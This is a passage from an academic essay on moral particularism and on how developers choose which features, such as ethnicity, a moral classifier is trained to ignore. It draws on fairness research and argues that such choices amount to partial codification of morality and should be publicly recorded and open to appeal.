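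Brown gives another example, from Kant. It is better that a virtuous person is happy and that a vicious person is unhappy. Suppose the value of happiness changes gradually with character. Then for someone in the middle, happiness makes no moral difference, and a pair of cases that differ only in whether that person is happy would suggest that happiness never matters.

Brown argues that Kant's view conflicts only with a naive kind of additivity, in which the value of "X and Y" equals the value of X plus the value of Y. This naive version fails because "X and X" is just X, so X would have to be worth twice its own value, which is possible only if everything is worth zero. Brown's corrected version adds the value of X to the value of "if X, then Y", which avoids counting anything twice.

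This saves additivity, but step 4 still fails. The added part is "if this person is virtuous, they are happy" in the virtuous person's case and "if this person is vicious, they are happy" in the vicious person's case. These parts can have different values, so a result from one case does not carry over to the other.

Even if each feature always added the same amount of wrongness, two matching verdicts could hide a feature's effect. Suppose pushing always adds 2 points, and every act that scores above 1 is wrong. An act that scores 10 without pushing would score 12 with it, and both versions would be labeled wrong. Rachels avoided this problem by asking which act was worse. Many moral datasets record only whether an act is wrong, so two cases with the same label are weaker evidence that a feature is irrelevant than Rachels's case of the two cousins.

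A single pair of cases can still refute the claim that a feature always matters. If the two cousins' cases are equally bad, then killing is not always worse than letting die when everything else is equal.

### Wording and persons

Rewording the description of a case, without changing what it conveys, should never change the correct verdict. This follows from supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, because rewording the description doesn't change the case. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this principle, including particularists.

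This invariance does not cover the words people use within the case. If Ana says "I promise" instead of "I'll try", she takes on a stronger commitment. So the formal wording of the exchange (W in the promise example) is less safe to ignore than the wording of the report.

The identity of the people involved is almost as safe to treat as irrelevant. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral judgments are universalizable. If we judge that Ana wronged Ben, we have to make the same judgment about any two people with the same properties in the same circumstances, and we can't make an exception because one of them is Ana. If Ana and Ben swapped places completely, including their characters, histories and promises, the verdict on whoever broke the promise would stay the same.

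Close relationships are only an apparent counterexample, because a person's identity matters in them through the relationship. A mother has a special reason to comfort her own daughter, even if a stranger's daughter is just like her. But her reason is that the child is her daughter, and any other mother in her position would have the same kind of reason.

Dancy took Hare's principle to imply that a reason in one case must count the same way in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading is open to objection. A holist can accept a weaker reading, on which the principle covers only cases that are alike in every respect except who is involved.

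But this weaker principle rules out very little. Real cases almost always differ in some other way, and even replacing the name "Ben" with "Jamal" can suggest a different ethnicity. The principle also allows racism, because a rule that disadvantages everyone with dark skin does not name any individual. Hare responded by asking racists whether they would accept their rule if they had dark skin themselves, but he conceded that a fanatic might say yes.

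### Skin colour, nationality and kinship

Skin colour can matter, but it is hard to find a case where it matters in itself. Suppose Ana has enough sunscreen for one of two friends, and the paler one will burn first. She has a reason to give it to the paler friend, but she wouldn't have this reason if both were equally likely to burn. The director of a film about Martin Luther King has a reason to cast a Black actor, because the actor has to portray King. People who defend affirmative action as a remedy for discrimination don't need to claim that skin pigment matters morally in itself, and neither do people who oppose it.

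Failing to find a case where skin colour matters morally doesn't prove that there isn't one. A better argument is that skin colour, unlike pain, seems unable to matter without a further explanation. If someone says an act is bad because it hurts, we understand the reason immediately, but if they say it is bad because of the victim's skin colour, we want to know what skin colour has to do with it.

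Nationality matters more often. A consul has to help her own country's citizens when they are stranded abroad, while a doctor in an emergency room should treat patients according to need. The consul's duty comes from her job, so nationality matters through an institution. The case is less clear when someone with no official role has to choose between donating to flood victims at home and to slightly worse-off victims abroad. Some people think fellow citizens have a claim on us simply as fellow citizens, while others think nationality matters only through institutions or past cooperation. Even the modest invariance, that nationality never matters in itself, is compatible only with the second view.

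Kinship is the weakest candidate for a feature that is irrelevant in every case. A father has a special reason to rescue his own child from a fire, and a judge has a special reason to withdraw when her son is on trial. Affection, dependence or the need for an impartial court can explain much of this. But suppose a man learns that a stranger is his half-brother and needs a kidney. They have no shared past and have made each other no promises, so most of these explanations don't apply. If the man has even a slightly stronger reason to donate to him than to another stranger, kinship seems to matter in itself. People's intuitions differ about whether he does.

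These results fit what Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, calls weak particularism, the view that some considerations always count in the same way and others vary. Causing pain to an animal, for example, plausibly always counts against an act, even if something else can outweigh it. A weak particularist cannot show that a particular consideration varies by saying that all reasons depend on context, and so has to examine the candidates one by one.

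### How people judge exceptions to rules

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected people's judgments on 148 short cases about breaking a rule. Two of the rules forbid cutting in line and interfering with someone else's property. The researchers invented the third, which forbids children at a summer camp from "cannonballing" into the pool. They varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit and who would be harmed.

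| Rule | Case | Share who allowed the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours. | 5% |
| Line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar. | 88% |
| Property | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all his neighbour's windows. | 3% |
| Property | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter. | 87% |
| Pool, to protect children's art from splashes | A small child jumps in quietly but makes a big splash. | 32% |
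| Pool, to protect an art class from noise | A child needs to escape from a bee. | 70% |

Participants favoured breaking the rule in 58 of the 148 cases. The case of the quiet child shows that one feature's relevance can depend on another. Her quietness does not protect the art from water, and most people thought she should not jump. If the rule had been about noise, her quietness would presumably have been a good excuse. The rule's purpose therefore works like an enabler, because it determines whether noise matters.

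But the study does not show that holism is true. In the diabetic's case, the people already in line may still have a claim to go first, which the medical need outweighs. In another of the study's cases, there is no art class that day, which seems to remove the reason for the rule. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish the two cases, but researchers could do so by also asking whether the person who broke the rule owes anyone an apology.

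Jin and colleagues say that rules have nearly infinite exceptions, yet they explain people's judgments about exceptions with only three considerations: the rule's purpose, whether the act is compatible with it, and what else is at stake. They prompted InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to address these before giving a verdict. Its F1 score rose from 54 to 64 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 64 to 66 percent, and always answering "no" would have been 61 percent accurate. InstructGPT was also barely better than guessing when asked about a rule's purpose. The three considerations may describe people's judgments well, but this experiment is only weak evidence for that.

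The participants all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may treat queues differently. The researchers also chose which features to vary, so they could not find exceptions that depended on features they had not considered.

### Irrelevant unless what?

If a feature matters only under certain conditions, C, a developer can replace the rule "always irrelevant" with "irrelevant unless C". The model must then give the same verdict on two cases that differ only in that feature, except where C holds. For skin colour, C might include cases about sunburn or casting an actor.

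The two ways of getting C wrong have different consequences. In the promise example, sixteen pairs of cases differ only in the asker's ethnicity. Each pair that the developer exempts doubles the number of functions that remain, so the training data must rule out more functions, and a discriminatory one may survive. But if the developer overlooks a single real exception, the constraint rules out the correct function, and more data cannot restore it while the constraint applies.

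It is unclear whether anyone could complete the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, but wrong again if the self-defence is excessive. Dancy argues that if we keep adding enablers, enablers of enablers and the absence of disablers, the list will eventually include every fact about the case, or so many that it becomes useless. But according to the handout, it is hard to think of more than three or four candidates for any of Dancy's own examples. Dancy could answer that even if a list happens to end, nothing guaranteed that it would.

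Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend moral principles in *Principled Ethics* (2006) without rejecting holism. They argue that a feature's role can vary from case to case according to a principle. On their reading of Kant, for instance, someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is compatible with Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise does not count at all. So the variation that Dancy describes does not rule out codifying morality.

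Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, for example, it would be no accident that pleasure is good in some cases and not in others.

McKeever and Ridge also have a positive argument for a finite list. A person with practical wisdom can judge a wide range of new cases reliably. They think this would be impossible unless a finite number of features could serve as reasons, with a finite number of enablers and disablers that work in regular ways. Critics respond that McKeever and Ridge overestimate practical wisdom, which may fail in completely new circumstances. Neither position offers much reassurance to a developer who worries about such circumstances.

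Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reach a similar conclusion from how people learn moral words in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. The moral facts depend on the non-moral facts, so some true conditional links the non-moral descriptions of right acts to rightness.
2. There are too many possible right acts for anyone to learn them individually.
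3. People nevertheless learn to use the word "right" competently.
4. They could only do this if right acts had something in common that a person can latch on to.
5. A conditional that states this common element is a moral principle.

Dancy rejects step 4. People learn to use the word "bird" from typical features, such as flying and having feathers, and still recognize a penguin as a bird because it has enough of them. They could learn "right" in the same way without finding anything that all right acts share.

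This is a good reply to the claim that right acts must share a single property. But a rule such as "has enough of the typical features" is also a pattern, and a neural network can learn such a pattern even if nobody can put it into words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore seem to be right that moral competence requires some learnable pattern. That does not mean that anyone could write the pattern down, or that any particular feature is irrelevant in every case. The pattern could be that skin colour usually does not matter but sometimes does.

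The length of the list of conditions also depends on the words we allow in it. "A promise binds unless the person did not make it freely" has only one condition. To say the same thing in purely descriptive terms, we would have to mention threats, deceit, extreme drunkenness, hypnosis and probably much else. Richard Holton proposes an even shorter solution, which is to add "and that's it" to a principle, meaning that no other moral principle overrides it in the case at hand. Similarly, "skin colour is irrelevant unless it affects something that matters" is true and complete, but a model would already have to have learned what matters in order to apply it.

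Dancy's idea of default reasons could let us do without a complete list. A default reason counts in a certain way unless something explains why it does not. If pain is bad by default, for example, we need an explanation only when it is not bad. We could extend this to irrelevance and treat skin colour as irrelevant by default. We would not need to explain why it doesn't matter in an ordinary case of broken promises, only why it does in the sunscreen case, where the explanation is the risk of burning.

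A moderate invariance penalty resembles one of Dancy's defaults, because enough contrary labels can override it. But an exception to one of Dancy's defaults needs an explanation, while training can override the penalty whenever doing so lowers the loss. A thousand biased labels could therefore override the penalty more easily than one correctly labelled case about sunburn.

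## Does choosing the irrelevant features amount to codifying morality?

A developer who trains a model to ignore skin colour, with or without exceptions, has made a moral decision that the labels did not contain. According to the relocation objection, something similar happens with all four methods, so they only change the place where people write morality down:

1. The labels leave many functions open, and each method narrows them by adding a choice about which features may affect the verdict.
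2. That choice is a moral judgment.
3. To constrain the model on cases that nobody has judged, the choice has to be general.
4. A general moral judgment that a training procedure applies automatically is a piece of codified morality.
5. So the methods do not avoid codification. They move it into the choice of features.

Premise 1 is easiest to see with attribution penalties and consistency losses, where the developer lists the irrelevant features. Editors of counterfactual pairs choose them by deciding what to change and whether the label stays the same. An explanation includes some facts and leaves others out, and explanation-based generalization required a whole theory of its subject in advance. Even with invariant risk minimization, where nobody names a feature, the result depends on which societies the developer collects data from.

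How worrying the conclusion is depends partly on whether McDowell is right that no code captures morality. If he is, a choice of features that works like a code will get some cases wrong. If he isn't, developers could in principle write a good code, but they would be writing it piecemeal, in masks and lists of word swaps that few outsiders read.

### An older dispute in law

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about the principle "treat like cases alike". Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argues that this principle has no content of its own, because we need other values to decide which people and which treatments are alike. Once we have those values, the principle is superfluous. Burton reports in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982) that Westen concluded equality should be "banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

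Suppose two people miss a loan repayment, one because she lost her job and the other because he forgot. A judge who thinks hardship is irrelevant condemns both, and a judge who thinks it is relevant excuses the first. Both judges treat like cases alike but disagree only about which cases are alike. Similarly, a consistency loss constrains nothing until someone specifies which changes should not matter. This supports premise 2, since the formula cannot supply that moral judgment.

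Westen's claim that the principle becomes superfluous applies less well here. A judge who already knows that hardship excuses a missed repayment can apply that rule to each borrower without comparing borrowers. But a developer may know that ethnicity is irrelevant without knowing the right verdict in either case, and in the promise example this knowledge was enough to eliminate every discriminatory function.

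In *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), Westen answered two of his article's critics, Chemerinsky and D'Amato, who believed that equality has moral content of its own. Someone who takes their side can admit that equality is not enough by itself and still think we need it, because it implies that treating people differently matters and requires a reason. Westen responds that the emptiness is part of what "equal" means.

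A demand for reasons seems to have some content, since it would require a developer to justify each difference between two verdicts, which is more than most developers do now. But it doesn't determine which reasons are good, so the slave owners in the earlier example could have met it by pointing to the victim's status.

### How different are two applicants?

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into a formula. Their classifier *M* gives each person a probability for each outcome, such as a 70 percent chance of admission to a university. For any two people *x* and *y*, it must satisfy:

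*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *D* is the difference between their probabilities, and *d* measures how different the two people are with respect to the task. If *d* is 0, their probabilities must be the same.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example that shows how much depends on *d*. Two applicants went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If *d* ignores wealth, the distance between them might be 0.01. A classifier that gives them chances of 90 and 70 percent then breaks the rule, because the difference of 0.2 is larger than the distance. If the designers had thought wealth relevant and set the distance at 0.3, the same classifier would have passed.

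Fleisher also compares two universities that use race in admissions. One trains its system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each university, someone could construct a *d* that makes its system pass. Most people see a large moral difference between the two, but they can't derive it from the idea of similarity without first deciding which uses of race are fair.

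Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this. They call justifying access to the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and say that their method works the same way whether or not the measure is correct. Fleisher criticizes the claim that the method defines fairness, because designers must make judgments about fairness before they can use it. He does not want to abandon the method.

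### Identity words that should change the verdict

The choice can be difficult even for single words. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to recognize toxic comments, defined as those rude enough to make people leave a discussion. With ordinary training, a network rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. The researchers added a consistency loss, which penalizes the network when its rating changes after one identity word is swapped for another.

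But some swaps should change the verdict. On many forums "That's so gay" is an insult but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among comments that people had labelled non-toxic, so in one version of the network they applied the consistency loss only to those comments. They admit that this rule of thumb misses some exceptions. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" is more likely to become toxic if the phrase is changed to "white power".

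Applied to all comments at its strongest setting, the consistency loss reduced the average gap between swapped versions of harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.002. Overall performance on ordinary test comments stayed the same. But among toxic comments with identity words, the network missed 83 that the ordinary network had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary network had missed. One of the researchers reviewed the 83 new errors and judged that in 27 of them, swapping the identity word could change the correct verdict. This was true of none of the 20 corrected cases.

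The benefits also depended on which words the researchers had listed. For identity words they had left out of training, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The network had mostly learned to treat the listed words as interchangeable, so whoever wrote the list decided which groups were protected.

### Asking the public

Developers can also let other people choose the irrelevant features. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. An algorithm looks for the matching that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several matchings tie. To find out how the public would break such ties, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not.

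| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |

The researchers kept the three most-mentioned attributes, but this selection still depended on their own decisions. They sorted the free-form answers into categories, gave age as an example in the question, and stopped after the third attribute because mentions dropped sharply after it. People who mentioned dependents favoured counting them by 18 to 5, yet a patient's children played no role in the algorithm.

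Answers to an open-ended question reflect what comes to mind as well as what people believe. Freedman and colleagues note that 30 participants might have wanted criminal record to count if asked directly. They present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using its results in a real exchange.

### What stays the same when someone's race changes?

Everyone in these examples assumes we know what it means to change one feature of a person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that we often don't know this for race. The title refers to a television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat him as a white man. Social scientists use the same logic in audit studies, where they present decision-makers with people who have identical credentials and vary only some sign of race. If the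 outcomes differ, they conclude that race caused the difference.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that this reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour. In her constructivist view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created racial categories and still give them their meaning. Race would then affect what a person's other characteristics mean, so two people could not be identical in every relevant respect except race. Her article is about detecting discrimination in policing and prosecution, but people who edit moral cases face the same difficulty.

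Suppose Ana promises to let Ben drive her car home at night but breaks the promise because the police on that route often mistreat drivers of his ethnicity. An editor then changes Ben's ethnicity. If ethnicity is just appearance or ancestry, the danger from the police is a separate fact, and the editor could keep it by giving the police another reason to stop him. Ana still has her excuse, so the label stays the same. A constructivist could reply that facing this danger is part of what belonging to that ethnic group means in that city. On that view, changing Ben's ethnicity removes the danger and Ana's excuse. The editor has to assume one of these views of ethnicity to label the edited case.

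Garg and colleagues cite Kohler-Hausmann and respond that they edit words, not people's identities. This is a reasonable answer for a toxicity classifier, which evaluates the words. But a moral classifier evaluates what Ana did to Ben, and the word for his ethnicity matters because of the information it gives about him. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe a related approach in social science, where most causal inference researchers now define the effect of race as the effect of perceiving someone's race. This makes the edit easier to carry out, but researchers commonly equate that effect with discrimination, which is a further claim about what discrimination is.

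Other methods allow race to have some effects and remove the rest. The developer draws a diagram of the paths, such as schooling or neighbourhood, through which race influences an outcome, then keeps only the effects that come through fair paths. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

### Excluding features leaves the verdicts open

A defender of the methods can reply that a list of irrelevant features is only a small part of a moral code, since "ethnicity is irrelevant" yields no verdict. In the promise example, excluding ethnicity and wording still left 256 possible functions. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about their similarity measure, which many classifiers can satisfy. Fleisher gives the extreme example of a university that treats similar people similarly by rejecting every applicant.

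This reply works well for attribution penalties and consistency losses, because neither contains any verdicts. It works for counterfactual pairs only to the extent that their edits preserve the label, since a label-changing pair specifies which verdict the model should give. It works least well for training on explanations, because an explanation can itself state a small moral principle, such as that Carla acted wrongly because she had promised, without deceit or serious harm.

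Even for penalties, the reply gets weaker as the list of excluded features grows, because a long enough list amounts to a moral code once a few labels are added. When *k* yes/no features remain, 2<sup>*k*</sup> labels are enough to settle every case. In the promise example, that means 32 labels with no exclusions and eight after excluding ethnicity and wording. If the developer also excluded deceit and harm, only the promise would remain, and two labels would settle every case. Labelling one broken promise "wrong" and one ordinary refusal "not wrong" would give the model a complete code, under which Ana would be wrong to keep her keys from a drunk friend.

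A short list of irrelevant features can also be wrong. McDowell's thesis is compatible with some features being irrelevant in every case. But nationality can be relevant to what a consul should do, so a developer who excludes it from a model that advises consuls has ruled out the correct function, even though they have codified little.

### Judging irrelevance one case at a time

Another reply rejects premise 3. An editor can decide that Ben's ethnicity is irrelevant to Ana's case without claiming that it is irrelevant in general. Holists about reasons should like this approach. It fits label-preserving pairs and the masks of Ross and colleagues, which are separate for each training example.

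Fairness researchers have tried something similar. In *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*, judges compare pairs of people, and the training procedure treats their answers as constraints. The answers don't have to fit any general measure of similarity. The paper proves generalization theorems for fairness as well as accuracy, but such theorems usually concern averages over new cases from the same source. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that if experts score only a sample of pairs, no method can guarantee fairness for every pair.

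The reply therefore avoids codification but brings underspecification back. Judging one pair doesn't stop a function from discriminating in the others, and real cases have far too many features for anyone to judge every pair.

The model also has to generalize from the pairs people do judge, and it may turn their particular judgments into a blanket rule. Garg and colleagues found this when they applied the consistency loss only to non-toxic comments. The average gap between swapped versions also fell in the toxic comments they had deliberately exempted, from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the network's internal representations of the identity words so similar that it could barely treat the words differently in any comment. The representations' average similarity was 0.81 at the strongest setting, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training, where 1 means identical direction. These were small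 networks from 2018, and a modern language model might keep the exemption better, but a developer would have to test for that.

Fleisher raises a different worry about relying on human judges, that averaging many judgments removes random errors but not a shared bias. Suppose 101 people judge a pair independently, and prejudice gives each only a 40 percent chance of being right. The majority will then be right only about 2 percent of the time, far less often than a single judge.

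Invariant risk minimization does not allow case-by-case judgment, because it keeps or drops a feature for whole datasets.

### Is it easier to agree on what to leave out?

One could also accept the relocation objection but deny that it matters much. People disagree about how much a promise weighs against a danger, but nearly everyone agrees that the colour of Ben's shoes is irrelevant. If something has to be codified, it may be better to codify what people agree on. Fleisher also argues that some moral values have no common measure, which would make it impossible to state the difference between two people as a single number. Excluding a feature doesn't require such a number, because people only have to answer yes or no.

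The kidney study allows a rough comparison. After the first survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 other people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problems). They fitted a model that gives each patient a score *p* and calculates the probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* as *p*<sub>i</sub>/(*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>).

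Their scores imply that about 70 percent of people would choose a 30-year-old with cancer in remission over a 30-year-old who drank heavily, and that about 60 percent would choose the heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who rarely drank. People agreed more about whether age should count at all, with 80 of 90 mentions in favour.

This supports the reply only weakly. The two surveys asked different people different kinds of questions, and the 90 mentions come only from people who thought of age, which the question had suggested. Those mentions are also about including a feature rather than excluding one. Freedman and colleagues report that most participants did not accept race as a basis for priority, but their table of counts covers only attributes that more people wanted to include than exclude.

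Their simulations also suggest that exact weights may matter less than expected. When the algorithm used the scores to break ties, young, healthy patients who rarely drank got a kidney nearly twice as often as old, heavy-drinking patients with cancer in remission. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed who got a kidney. So in this setting people would need to agree only on a ranking, not on precise weights.

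This reply works best for attribution penalties and consistency losses with short lists of irrelevant features. It gives less support to counterfactual pairs, because an editor has to decide every other detail of the case, and people who agree that ethnicity is irrelevant may disagree about whether the edited case should keep Ben's danger from the police. People can also agree on a general exclusion but disagree about what it means. Two people may both say that race should not affect university admissions, but one may think that adding points to a Black applicant's test score violates this principle, while the other thinks it corrects for a violation.

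People can also agree on something false. In the imaginary slave-owning societies, most free people surveyed would have said that the suffering of the enslaved was irrelevant. As that example showed, invariant risk minimization is especially vulnerable to such shared errors.

### Reasons that need judgment to apply

The last reply targets premise 4. A principle codifies morality, in the sense McDowell rejects, only if someone can apply it without further moral judgment. "It was wrong because it was cruel" does not meet this condition. Suppose a woman reads her friend's terrible exam result aloud at dinner. This may be affectionate if the friends tease each other about everything, but it may be cruel if he has been hiding his failure from his parents. To tell which it is, someone must already understand what matters about the situation.

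Philosophers call concepts like "cruel" thick ethical concepts because they describe and evaluate at the same time. In *Detecting Discrimination In Policing* (2015), Kohler-Hausmann borrows the term from Bernard Williams. She thinks discrimination is a thick ethical concept. If so, we can't define it as a difference in outcome that race causes and then measure it without making moral judgments. In her 2019 article, she says that a theory of discrimination needs both an account of the practices that create the categories and a moral theory of what is fair.

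This reply works for training on explanations, which can use such words freely. Claude's constitution relies on them when it favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Editors of counterfactual pairs can also follow an instruction that uses a thick concept, such as to rewrite a scene so that the remark is no longer cruel. But the two versions in the finished pair differ only in the details the editors changed, and the model has to work out what those details have in common.

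Attribution penalties can't easily use a thick concept such as cruelty directly. A mask needs a definite value for each input, a penalty on an internal direction needs examples from which to compute that direction, and a consistency loss needs pairs of cases. Someone therefore has to turn "ignore whatever has no bearing on cruelty" into specific masks, examples or pairs before training starts, which is the codification the reply was meant to avoid.

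With explanations, nobody has to choose the irrelevant features, but the model then has to supply the judgment. Two models could both learn to say that cruelty is wrong and still disagree about the dinner. Karvonen and Marks's tests of hiring models are a warning, because telling the models not to discriminate stopped working in realistic scenarios. A language model is trained on text that uses the word "discriminate" in a huge number of contexts, so it probably starts with a better grasp of the word than any set of labels could provide. But a developer still has to compare the model's judgments with people's on new cases to find out whether that grasp is good enough.

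Together, the replies show that premise 4 is too broad, because training on thick concepts doesn't codify them and a short list of exclusions codifies only a small part of morality. But none of them refutes premise 2. In each method, somebody either makes a moral choice that affects cases they have never seen or leaves that choice to the model.

### Who should choose, and what should they record?

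Currently, whoever builds the system usually chooses which features are irrelevant. Garg and colleagues wrote their own rule for exempting comments, and one of them decided which errors involved a legitimate difference. This is normal in research, but a company that sells a moral classifier has an incentive to make cheap and uncontroversial choices.

Dwork and colleagues do not trust the company that classifies people to choose the measure of similarity. They suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organization could propose it, and that it should be public and open to continual revision. They also have a separate party hold the data and apply the fairness condition. The company may pursue its own goals within the limits set by the measure.

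Expertise settles only some of the questions. A doctor can say how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects, but Freedman and colleagues point out that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for deciding how much it matters that a patient has small children. They would want a real kidney exchange to consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, though they say the best mix isn't clear.

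A vote has the opposite weakness: it gives everyone a say but can confirm a prejudice that most voters share. The people an exclusion affects are often the first to notice what it misses. A borrower who lost her job, for example, knows why her hardship is more than a proxy for her ethnicity. But she has a stake in the answer, so it would be odd to let her decide alone. It seems more important that she can find out what the developer decided and appeal to someone who does not work for the developer.

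She needs more than the training code for that. Most people can't interpret a mask or a direction in a model's activations, but a record like the one below would give her something specific to dispute. The entries are invented.

| Entry | Example for a model that judges missed loan repayments |
|---|---|
| Excluded feature | The borrower's ethnicity |
| Changes used in training | Swapped names and words that reveal ethnicity |
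| Facts held fixed | Income, savings, dependents |
| Exceptions | The lender charged the borrower more because of her ethnicity |
| Who chose, and why | Panel members, their reasons and any dissent |
| Checks | Two outsiders read 200 edited pairs and rejected nine |

The borrower would notice that job loss is missing from the facts held fixed. She could then submit two cases that differ only in whether the borrower lost her job, and ask why the model gives them the same verdict. Without the exception, a developer could count every verdict that mentions discrimination by the lender as a failure of invariance. Readers can use the number of rejected pairs to judge how far to trust the rest, which they couldn't do from a statement that experts checked the data.

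For invariant risk minimization, the developer should record which societies or periods supplied the data and which features the model stopped using. For training on explanations, the developer should record the instructions used to produce the explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI both removed such instructions before training, so someone who inspected only the finished training data would not see them.

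Publishing the record achieves little if the developer alone rules on complaints, or never retrains the model after a complaint is upheld. This matters most for exclusions that training enforces strictly, because more data cannot correct them. An overlooked exception to one of these will probably last until someone outside the project presents a case that exposes it.
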